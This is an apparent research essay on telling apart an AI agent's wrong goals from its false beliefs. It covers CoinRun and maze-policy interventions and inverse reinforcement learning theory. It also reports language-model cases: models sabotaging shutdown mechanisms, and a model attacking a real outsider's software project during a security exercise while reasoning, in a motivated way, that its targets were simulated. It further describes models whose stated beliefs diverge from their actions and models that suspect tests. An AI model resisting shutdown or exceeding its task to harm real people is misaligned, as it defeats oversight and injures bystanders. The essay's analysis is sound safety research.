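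| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit greatly increased collisions with buzzsaws and hardly affected anything else. The edited agent could still partly detect buzzsaws, since the original agent did much worse than the edited agent when the buzzsaws were invisible. The other edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

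These collisions are capability failures, because the researchers had damaged the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws. An observer who saw only the collisions might think the agent had stopped trying to avoid them. The moved coin calls for the reverse edit, repairing the agent's detection of coins in unfamiliar places and changing nothing else. If the agent then fetched the coin, the original failure was one of perception. This test requires a detector to repair, however, and jbkjr and Langosco found no feature that detected coins independently of context.

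*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network from Langosco and colleagues that controls a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

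Three distances between places in the maze were enough to predict the choice with 82.4% accuracy. The mouse was less likely to go for cheese that was many steps away and, for a given number of steps, less likely to go for cheese that was farther away in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals in different contexts. However, straight-line distance doesn't affect how long the mouse takes to reach the cheese, so its influence suggests that the mouse notices nearby cheese more easily. A mouse that only wants cheese, but often overlooks distant cheese and then goes where cheese used to be, would behave in much the same way. Mini and colleagues themselves describe the pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated", although they are cautious about whether straight-line distance is a cause.

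They then found eleven *channels* that track the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, called activations, that corresponds to positions in the maze. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They could often send the mouse to a chosen spot by raising one of the 32,768 activations in that layer, though moving the cheese worked better.

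Mini and colleagues call this retargeting the policy, which suggests that the edit changed its goal. But they also write that the edited network behaves "as if the cheese were at that location", which describes a false belief about where the cheese is. On that description, the mouse wants cheese both before and after the edit.

Another of their edits made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, seemingly by removing information about the cheese's location rather than a general desire for cheese. They recorded how the activations differ with and without cheese in a maze, and subtracted this difference while the mouse was moving. This usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, with exceptions in a few mazes. A difference recorded in one maze also seemed to work in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze, whereas an edit that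 removed a general desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is.

One result fits a goal failure better than a capability failure. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze where the cheese was far from the training region, the mouse ignored that location and kept heading towards the corner. If the channels register the cheese but the mouse ignores it, failing to see the cheese cannot fully explain the behaviour. However, the signal might be too weak for the rest of the network to use, which would also be a capability failure.

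A later study, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, edited an agent that collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before reaching a gem. In a maze with no locks, where it could reach any key directly, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time instead, and it still navigated competently.

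This too looks like a change of goal, but the edited agent could also be acting as if it already had the blue key. The study found that activations rise during normal play as the agent collects objects, so raising them all imitates a later stage of the game. According to the study, the edit may not work through the mechanism that the network normally uses to choose a target. The experiment shows that the choice of target can change while the ability to navigate remains, but it does not show whether the edit changed what the agent wants or what it takes the situation to be.

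### Whether a retrained agent is a different agent

Langosco and colleagues trained new agents with the coin moved in 2% of training levels, and these agents failed less often. A commenter on the 2021 post puts the drop at about two thirds. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also learned to collect coins placed elsewhere.

Such small changes are not always enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used three mouse-in-a-maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended and the wrong goal require different behaviour. With standard training, the failure persisted until this share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. Langosco and colleagues had not tested any share between zero and 2%.

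The retrained agents behind the 2% result are different agents from the original, so their success arguably does not show what the original lacked. Nor does it show that the original was close to wanting the coin or close to recognising it. Even an identically trained agent can be a poor guide to the original: in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, repeating the same training with a different random seed could change an agent's preference.

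The objection has less force if researchers continue to train the original agent. Brown and Young trained 96 of their agents on one object and then on a second. After the second stage, the agents were still attracted to features of the first object, even those the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value the second object's other feature less than they otherwise would have. An agent's behavior after further training thus depends partly on what it had learned before, so it can be evidence of that earlier learning.

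Shah and colleagues test for capability by checking whether an agent can quickly be tuned to do the task, but tuning changes the agent and might add the missing skill instead of revealing it. Their comparison with learning from scratch only partly solves this problem. If the original agent learns the task much faster than a new one, it must already have had some useful ability, but not necessarily the skill in dispute. The CoinRun agent can already run, jump and avoid enemies, so it would probably learn to fetch moved coins faster than a new agent even if it had never recognised a coin.

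Shah and colleagues call quick tuning "a thorny question", but one of their examples suggests a stricter test. An assistant books flights by giving weights to cost, number of stops and night flights. If tuning means changing these weights, the assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive itinerary but not the one with the fewest daytime flights, because that would require a feature it does not have. Similarly, tuning a CoinRun agent would reveal a capability if it gave more weight to an existing coin feature, but would add a capability if it had to build a coin detector.

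Researchers could approximate this test by freezing the early layers of the network, which process the image, and retraining only the later ones. If the agent quickly learned to fetch moved coins, the early layers must already have carried the information it needed. Trinh and colleagues found that their agent's internal features did not capture whether a coin was present, so the retraining might fail.

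In the closest experiment to quick tuning in *CoinRun*, an agent received 100,000 further steps of training on levels with moved coins, compared with 200 million steps in the standard agent's original training. It then got the coin in 71.70% of levels and went back for coins that the standard agent left behind. The experiment tested more than tuning, because the method first used images from the new levels to work out two possible reward functions, and a person could then pick the right one. The paper also did not measure how well a new agent would do after the same 100,000 steps. The speed of the improvement suggests that the agent already had most of the skills it needed, which would make the original failure a goal failure under Shah and colleagues' definition. But the further training could have taught the agent either to recognise coins in new places or to value them, and the score would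 be the same in both cases.

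## Intervention tests on language model agents

The CoinRun policy could detect a change only if it appeared on the screen, whereas an experimenter can try to correct a language model's beliefs by telling it something in text. If the model then behaves as intended, a false belief seems to have caused its earlier failure. If it understands the correction but keeps behaving the same way, a wrong goal looks more likely. Researchers have run this test on models that resisted being shut down and on models that attacked real computer systems during security exercises.

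### Clarifying the order to shut down

In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and continued with the problems. OpenAI's o3 sometimes did this even when Palisade had warned it in the instructions that such a message might come and told it to comply.

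A model that resists shutdown might have a wrong goal, such as surviving, or finishing the task even when told to stop. It might also want to obey but have a false belief about which instruction takes priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, tested for this false belief by stating in the prompt that complying with a shutdown came before the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini then stopped resisting. The researchers also removed the conflict by asking for a shutdown only after the task was finished, and the models complied perfectly. A model that wanted to survive would still have had a reason to resist, so this result counts against a survival drive.

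It is harder to tell a misunderstanding from an excessive drive to finish. A model with a strong drive to finish, but a stronger one to obey explicit orders, would also resist when the order was vague and stop when it was clear. The added sentence clarified what the user wanted but also made the order stronger. Gemini's reasoning gives some support to the misunderstanding explanation, since the model often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve.

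Palisade's researchers replied that they had never blamed a survival drive, and they agreed that something like a drive to complete tasks explained much of the behaviour. They had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disobeyed. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. How often a model resisted depended on how strong and clear the instruction was and on where it appeared. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for a session, than in the user's message. Ambiguity alone does not easily explain this, because the instruction is equally clear in both places.

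The case for a goal failure is weaker for the models that stopped resisting once the clarifying sentence was added. If a model still resists after being told clearly what takes priority, misunderstanding is a much less convincing explanation.

### Telling the attacker that its target is real

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most severe case, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected with the exercise. AISI (2026) says this case caused no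 real-world harm.

The model had stated that this person, the project's maintainer, was simulated. If it believed that, one could describe the attack as a competent attempt at a permitted task, based on a false belief that the maintainer wasn't real.

To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario from just before a key step in the attack. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary to stay within the model's length limit. The researchers edited this summary, first replacing misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then making as many as 16 clarifications. Some stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise, one stated that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and others removed details that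 the model had cited as signs of a simulation.

Researchers ran the model 25 times with no clarifications, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16 clarifications. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. Separately, the researchers gave the model the same summaries and asked whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was out of scope.

With about four clarifications, the model answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. If a false belief about the maintainer had fully explained the attacks, they should have become rarer as the model's answers improved.

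When the researchers also added a section repeating that the maintainer was real and ordering the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The model could therefore read the summary and act on it. It mostly obeyed a prohibition, but being told that a stranger would be harmed was not enough to stop it. In the shutdown experiment, the sentence that worked also told the models what to do. Neither experiment shows a model returning to the intended behaviour just because someone corrected a fact.

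Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this looks like a goal failure. The model was capable of leaving the maintainer alone, and its actions were consistent with the goal of finishing the exercise by any route nobody had expressly forbidden.

Good behaviour can also reflect either good goals or a lack of skill. Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Opus 5.5's reasoning for holding back mainly cited harm or the limits of the task, whereas GPT-5.5's mainly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's restraint may therefore partly reflect a lack of skill, in which case a more capable model with the same goals would behave worse.

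### False beliefs that suit the task

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

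Random mistakes would have gone in both directions. Less capable Anthropic models also made fewer of these mistakes, so a general lack of reasoning ability is a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tends towards whatever conclusion lets it continue. As the attack went on, the model became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated, even with all 16 clarifications in the summary. The researchers had another model judge whether the new evidence in each run linked the maintainer to the exercise. That model found evidence against a link in 18 of 25 runs and evidence for a link in only one.

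This makes it harder to separate a wrong goal from a false belief. Describing the attack as an honest mistake assumes that the belief could be corrected without changing the goal. If the drive to finish the task produces the belief, correcting the belief may have little lasting effect, because the model will find another reason to continue. The model would still have had a false belief, but its goal would explain why it had that belief.

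However, Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this is indirect, since they had little information about how the model was trained. A more ordinary bias might also explain much of it. A model that decided early on that everything around it was simulated, and interpreted all later evidence accordingly, would make one-sided mistakes whether or not they helped it finish.

Anthropic investigated other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during one incident, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident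 itself, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps. It could evidently interpret the evidence, but it rarely did so during the task.

The researchers then restarted the model from points in the original record, with different additions.

| Addition to the record | What Mythos 5 then did |
|---|---|
| Signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificates | Went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before |
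| A line stating outright that the server was live on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated route in 22% of runs |
| A reminder of which systems were in scope, as the latest message | Stopped at once in 90% of runs |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped at once in 40% of runs |

When the model was about to commit to the attack, it noted that the internet might be real in about 11% of runs without signs of a real internet and about 88% of runs with them. As in AISI's replay, the model's statements changed much more than its actions.

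Surprisingly, the outright statement worked where AISI's 16 clarifications had failed. Placement may partly explain the difference, since the effect of the scope reminder wore off within a few turns. Anthropic put its statement directly before the decision, while AISI put its clarifications in a long summary and let the model continue for many turns. The model in AISI's replay had also already begun its attack.

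Two other models in Anthropic's investigation fit the false-belief account better. An internal research model had concluded that it was in a replica of the internet. Near the end of the incident, it recognised a real company and stopped, but when researchers replayed this moment, it backed off only 5.5% of the time. The model backed off every time when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the situation was a simulation. With a neutral opening, it backed off 14% of the time, so interrupting its reasoning does not explain the effect.

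Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was within the scope of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its mistake was about permission, so telling it that the company was real would have tested a belief it already held.

### Telling and believing

All these tests rely on the weak assumption that a model believes what it is told. A model that continues as before after a correction may have the wrong goal, but it may also have doubted the correction, or accepted it and later stopped taking it into account.

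Asking a model what it believes is an imperfect check. In AISI's replay, six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they answered that attacking would harm real people. When asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic first reported that its models attacked because they believed their targets were simulated, but later withdrew this claim, writing that it should not have relied solely on what the models said they believed.

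A question may also lead the model to consider something it otherwise would not have. In AISI's replay, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs where a model attacked, depending on the model. In the other runs, the model may have had the relevant information but not used it, which is neither quite a false belief nor clearly a decision to accept the harm.

Researchers can also look for a model's beliefs in its internal activity. Anthropic used a tool that turns this activity into a written description. At 19% of the steps where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the tool's output indicated that they were real. This suggests the model may have had doubts it did not express, but the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic regards the result as weak evidence.

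Being told that a stranger is real may even make a model suspect a test. In AISI's replay, that suspicion would have been correct, since the researchers simulated everything the model saw. Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of runs that its results might be simulated, so suspicion probably explains little of its behaviour there. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs in the 100 security exercises that its results were fabricated, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replay.

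A model that suspects it is being tested may attack more or less often than it otherwise would. It may attack because it thinks nothing is real and expects no harm, or behave unusually well because it thinks researchers are checking its conduct. Anthropic's newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but were also more likely to recognise a test of alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better goals. When this happens, the intervention has the same flaw as the flashing coin, because it affects behaviour other than through the belief it was meant to change.

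### Measuring the skills first

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) measure the skills that a task requires rather than trying to correct a belief. They then calculate how well an agent with those skills would do if it used them fully, and compare this with what the model achieves. Their tasks involve simulated blocks and require a model to gather information, think through a problem and carry out a plan.

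Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and can measure the blocks only roughly. The researchers first test separately how well it measures blocks and how reliably it stacks them. From these results, they calculate that an agent with the same skills would build towers averaging 50 centimetres, while choosing blocks at random would give 30. If the model's towers average 40, its score is

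(40 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.5.

A score of 1 would mean that the model used its skills fully, and a score of 0 that it did no better than chance. The numbers here are made up, but Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did not fully use their skills. Prompts that encouraged the models to try harder had only a moderate effect.

A low score is evidence that the model's poor result did not come from a lack of the measured skills. For example, the model might measure each block once when it could have averaged several measurements. This helps in disputes about redescription, because a defender of the capability reading has to name another skill the model lacked.

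A model could measure and stack well in short tests but lose track of its measurements when it has to do both, which would lower its score just as a lack of interest in tall towers would. The method also assumes that the model tries during the separate tests. If it is careless there too, the researchers will underestimate its skills and overestimate how fully it uses them. Even when a low score correctly reflects a lack of effort towards the assigned goal, it does not show what other goal the model has, if any.

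One can read AISI's replay as a rough version of this comparison. The direct questions tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise that its attack would harm a real person, and it usually could after enough clarifications. An agent that had this skill, used it and cared about the person would have stopped, but Mythos 5 never stopped without being ordered to. The comparison therefore favours a goal failure, unless Mythos 5 lacked the skill of remembering the person unprompted during a long task. The questions could not measure that skill because asking them reminded the model of the person.

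## Requiring the same goal across environments

An observer who explains each intervention separately can always find a goal that fits. The observer could say that the CoinRun agent wanted the coin in training, the wall in the next set of levels, and open space once it could pass through the wall. Together, these explanations don't help predict what the agent will do next. The invariance requirement rules them out by allowing only one goal for all the situations.

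### The formal requirement

Let *C* be the class of environments in which the observer watches the agent, and let π(*e*) be the agent's policy in environment *e*. To get from a goal to a prediction, the observer also needs a model of the agent's rationality, called a *planner*. A planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It stands for everything that lies between the agent's goal and its actions, including errors and false beliefs. The simplest planner returns the best available policy in each environment. If *P*(*R*, *e*) is the policy that the planner returns for reward function *R* in environment *e*, the requirement is:

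attribute *R* to the agent only if *P*(*R*, *e*) = π(*e*) for every *e* in *C*.

Both *R* and *P* must stay the same across environments. The planner can take the environment into account, since the best route to a coin differs from level to level. But the observer may not replace a well-informed planner with an ignorant one whenever a result doesn't fit the proposed goal.

If no reward function passes, the agent has no single goal under that planner. If several pass, the requirement does not determine which one is the goal. If only one passes (ignoring differences that never affect behaviour), the observations *identify* the goal.

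### A corridor with seven cells

Suppose an agent moves left or right along a corridor whose cells are numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. In training it always starts in cell 1, the coin is in cell 7, and the agent learns to go there. Its goal might be to reach the coin, the right-hand end of the corridor, or cell 7 in particular. Assume for now that it knows the layout and takes the shortest route to its goal.

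The tester first moves the coin to cell 3 and the start to cell 5. An agent whose goal is the coin now goes left, while an agent whose goal is the far end or cell 7 goes right. The start has to move because an agent starting in cell 1 would cross cell 3 and pick up the coin whichever goal it had. The far end and cell 7 are the same place in a seven-cell corridor, so the tester then lengthens the corridor to nine cells to separate those two goals.

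| Goal | Training | Coin in 3, start in 5, seven cells | Coin in 3, start in 5, nine cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, location known | Goes to 7 | Goes to 3 | Goes to 3 |
| Far end | Goes to 7 | Goes to 7 | Goes to 9 |
| Cell 7 | Goes to 7 | Goes to 7 | Goes to 7 |
| Coin, believed to be at the far end | Goes to 7 | Goes to 7 | Goes to 9 |

If the agent goes to cell 7, then 7 again, then 9, "far end" is the only one of the first three goals that fits. But the last row of the table fits equally well, because an agent that wants the coin and always believes it is at the far end will go there however long the corridor is and wherever the coin is. Testing more corridors would therefore not distinguish this agent from one that wants the far end.

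The verdict therefore depends on where the planner locates the coin. If the planner has the coin's correct location, the first test rules out the coin as a goal, and the failure is a goal failure. If it always represents the coin as being at the far end, "coin" and "far end" both pass every test, and the requirement can't determine whether the failure is one of goal or capability.

The requirement still limits what a defender of the coin reading can say. Someone who claims that the agent believed the coin was in cell 7 cannot explain why it went on to cell 9. They have to claim instead that it believed the coin was at the far end, which commits them to predicting that it will also go to the far end of an eleven-cell corridor.

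The observer must also decide what counts as the same goal. A reward function assigns numbers to *states*, which are descriptions of the situation at a given moment. If the state is only the agent's cell number, rewarding cell 7 uses the same function in every corridor, but rewarding the coin requires a different function each time the coin moves. An agent that fetched the coin in every corridor would then fail the requirement, so the state has to include the coin's position.

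### What more environments can settle

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask which uncertainties an experimenter can remove by choosing the environments.

No experiment can determine the units of an agent's reward, or whether the same amount has been added to every state, because neither affects behaviour. For example, values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states describe the same goal as values of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Experiments also cannot rule out that an agent is indifferent to everything, because such an agent might do anything, including exactly what a coin-seeker would do. Amin and Singh regard the choice of units as superficial and do not require a method to recognise indifference.

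Observing the agent in more environments resolves other uncertainties. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value square *y* a little and pass through it when doing so doesn't lengthen the path. The experimenter rearranges the walls and finds that the agent goes to *y* if *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4. So the agent values both squares, and the distances give some indication of how much it values each.

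If the experimenter can make any action lead to any state, a small number of experiments is enough to measure how much the agent values each state. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament. Then, in each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent, which shows where the state's value lies between the two extremes. Each experiment with these gambles halves the uncertainty for all the states at once, so seven such experiments are enough to place every state to within a hundredth of the range.

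Few experimenters have this much control. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid, where one square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the standard methods they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

Their results assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, so it must know what its actions will do in an environment it has just entered. The experimenter must know this too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* considers these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. They also fail for the CoinRun policy whenever a change to the environment doesn't appear on the screen.

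### When two environments are enough

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume a different kind of rationality. Their agent chooses partly at random but favours better actions, according to a formula the observer knows. The observer can therefore infer from the odds how much better the agent considers one action than another. For example, with the formula's randomness setting at 1, an agent that goes right 73% of the time and left otherwise values going right about one unit more than going left.

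One environment is still not enough to determine the reward function. In the seven-cell corridor, the reward function has 14 unknown numbers, one for each action in each cell. The policy gives only the probability of going right from each of the seven cells, which leaves seven numbers undetermined. The observer cannot tell whether the agent steps right because the step itself is rewarded or because it leads to reward later.

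A second environment can separate two candidate goals if actions have different consequences there. Swapping the controls, as suggested for CoinRun, separates an agent that likes being on the right from one that likes pressing the "right" button. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, if any single reward fits both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when this fails. One can often reshape a reward without changing the best policy in a given environment. If a different reshaping in each environment produces the same new reward, observing the agent in both cannot identify the original.

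Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this condition into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For the corridor, it has 14 equations in 14 unknowns, and 13 of the equations must be independent, since the constant can never be determined. The normal and swapped controls pass this check, so how the environments differ matters more than how many there are. In practice they should differ a lot, because otherwise small errors in measuring the policies can lead to large errors in the reward.

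The theorem can misidentify the goal of an agent that does not know about the swap. Suppose the agent presses the same buttons as before, with the same probabilities. This policy is optimal, whatever the buttons do, if the reward for each action is proportional to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. Because the two environments are different enough, this is also the only reward that fits both, apart from the constant. The theorem therefore identifies the agent's goal as pressing these buttons. But the agent may have wanted the coin and not known that the controls had changed. Because the theorem assumes that the agent knows the consequences of its actions, it treats the agent's ignorance as a preference. The result is in effect the reflex reading of CoinRun, expressed as a goal.

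Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of environments can identify the reward if the state includes a variable that changes independently of the agent, such as the weather or the stock market. For example, an agent might value having a lamp in the corridor lit, but if the lamp switches on and off by itself and the agent cannot affect it, nothing the agent does will show this. The uncertainty is harmless as long as the agent cannot control the lamp. If someone later gives it a switch, any preference about the lamp, which never affected its behaviour in the tests, will begin to do so.

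### When beliefs are also unknown

The problem is harder if the observer must also infer the agent's beliefs. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review how economists and computer scientists infer preferences and beliefs from behaviour. The unknowns are the reward function, the agent's beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much it discounts future rewards. By their way of counting, the seven-cell corridor has 106 unknowns, and the policy still supplies only seven numbers.

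Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Assuming it would settle the dispute over the coin by ruling out the false belief in advance. They report that observers can sometimes infer beliefs from a known reward instead. For example, a professional tennis player presumably wants to win the game, so the reward can be set to 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some further restrictions on the form of the beliefs, observers can then use the directions of the player's serves to infer how likely the player thinks each serve is to succeed.

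Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result of this kind for agents that can pursue many different goals on request. The observer gives the agent choices between goals and infers from its decisions how it expects the world to behave. The accuracy of this inference depends on how many steps a goal can have before the agent becomes unreliable. If the agent always does as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps, the observer can estimate a probability whose true value is 0.5 to within 0.1. But the method requires an agent that pursues the goals it is given, which is in doubt when a goal failure is suspected.

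If the planner is completely unknown, even observing the agent in every possible environment does not determine its goal.

### The uncertain medical AI

A more modest approach is to assume that the agent's beliefs were accurate in training and ask what this implies in other environments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and wants as many patients as possible to do well. It has learned exactly how patients fare under each. A hospital then considers using it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a level that 40% of patients had in training.

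The training data show what happens to this 40%. All of them do well on treatment 1 and half of them on treatment 0. As a share of all patients, this is 0.4 against 0.2, so treatment 1 is ahead by 0.2. The data do not show how the other 60% would respond at the new blood pressure. At worst for treatment 1, they would all do well on treatment 0 and none on treatment 1, which would change its lead to

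0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

At worst for treatment 0, the reverse would happen, and its lead would be

−0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8.

Bellot and colleagues call the difference an AI expects between two options its *preference gap*. The minimum gap is negative in both directions, so the observer cannot rule out either choice. They show this with two models of how the treatments work. Both match the training data exactly, but treatment 1 is better for the new patients in one model and treatment 0 is better in the other. The observer does not know which model the AI has learned.

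Suppose the first model is true and the AI picks treatment 0. Only 20% of the new patients then do well, compared with 80% on treatment 1. An AI that wanted patients to do well, and had learned everything it could from the training data, might have made the same choice, even though that choice could look like a goal failure. Formally, the planner now returns a range of policies for the new environment, including both treatments, instead of a single one.

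The range is narrower if the new environment has more in common with training. If 90% of patients in training already had the new blood pressure, with the same success rates, these patients would give treatment 1 a lead of 0.45. The other 10% could reduce that lead by at most 0.10, to 0.35. An AI that still chose treatment 0 would have to have a different goal, have had false beliefs about training, or be choosing badly given its own goal and beliefs.

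Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs about training are only approximately right, by one measure of error, the two minimum gaps fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the real measure at least 90% of the time when a patient is well. The gaps are then −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's notion relates to health, both gaps are −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer can infer nothing about the AI's choice from the observations. The same is true if the AI knows that something about the patients has changed but the nature of the change is unspecified.

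Observing the AI in more environments helps as long as its beliefs are accurate in each of them. This condition is not met when the AI has a false belief about a new environment, as the CoinRun agent supposedly does about the coin.

The main results differ in what they recover and what they assume:

| Result | What the observer recovers | How the agent chooses | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|---|
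| Amin and Singh | The reward, up to units and a constant | Optimally | What its actions do in every environment |
| Cao and colleagues | The reward, up to a constant | Partly at random, by a known formula | What its actions do in both environments |
| Richens and colleagues | A model of the environment | Well enough on goals the observer sets | Which goal it has been set |
| Bellot and colleagues | A range of possible choices | Optimally, according to its own model | What its actions did in training |

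### Consistent preferences in a maze

Experiments can show how closely trained agents meet this requirement. Brown and Young's 108 maze agents are a good test because each saw only one object at a time in training. When the agents later had to choose between two objects, their choices were largely consistent. The 276 test pairs came from 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that was new to the agents.

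Brown and Young fitted scores to each agent's choices on the assumption that the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. This is a demanding condition, because an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time must then choose A over C about 88% of the time. Even so, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

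This comes close to meeting the invariance requirement, with one set of values and one model of rationality covering 276 situations. Strictly, an agent fails if its scores get even one pair wrong. But some pairs were presumably so close that chance decided which object came out ahead, so a practical version of the requirement needs a tolerance that someone has to choose.

The scores are also based on averages over many mazes, so they would hide a preference that depended on distance. Mini and colleagues' mouse, for example, was more likely to go for cheese that was nearby. All the agents used the same network design, and the researchers trained each only once.

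Brown and Young then predicted preferences from training alone. They modelled how training changes the value of each colour and shape, using 57 parameters shared across 298 agents. When they fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, it also successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. This makes it less likely that the scores are just a convenient after-the-fact summary.

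### The useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested how well GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, could reach a goal square on a grid. The model received each grid as text, with the whole layout visible, and chose one move at a time. The researchers reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. "Reach the goal square" was therefore a good description of what the model was trying to do across this class of environments.

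The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

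The last figure is only weak evidence of a second goal, because both paths were optimal. An agent that aimed only to reach the goal square could take either, and a slight habit would be enough to make it prefer one. The detours in the grid without a door are stronger evidence because they took extra moves. The researchers suggest that the model may associate keys with progress in games. This again leaves open whether the model has a wrong goal, getting keys, or a false belief that keys are useful.

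In the plain grids without keys, the researchers looked for false beliefs more directly by training a program to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have made these moves because its picture of the grid was wrong, while its goal stayed the same. Some of the matches must be coincidences, though, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal.

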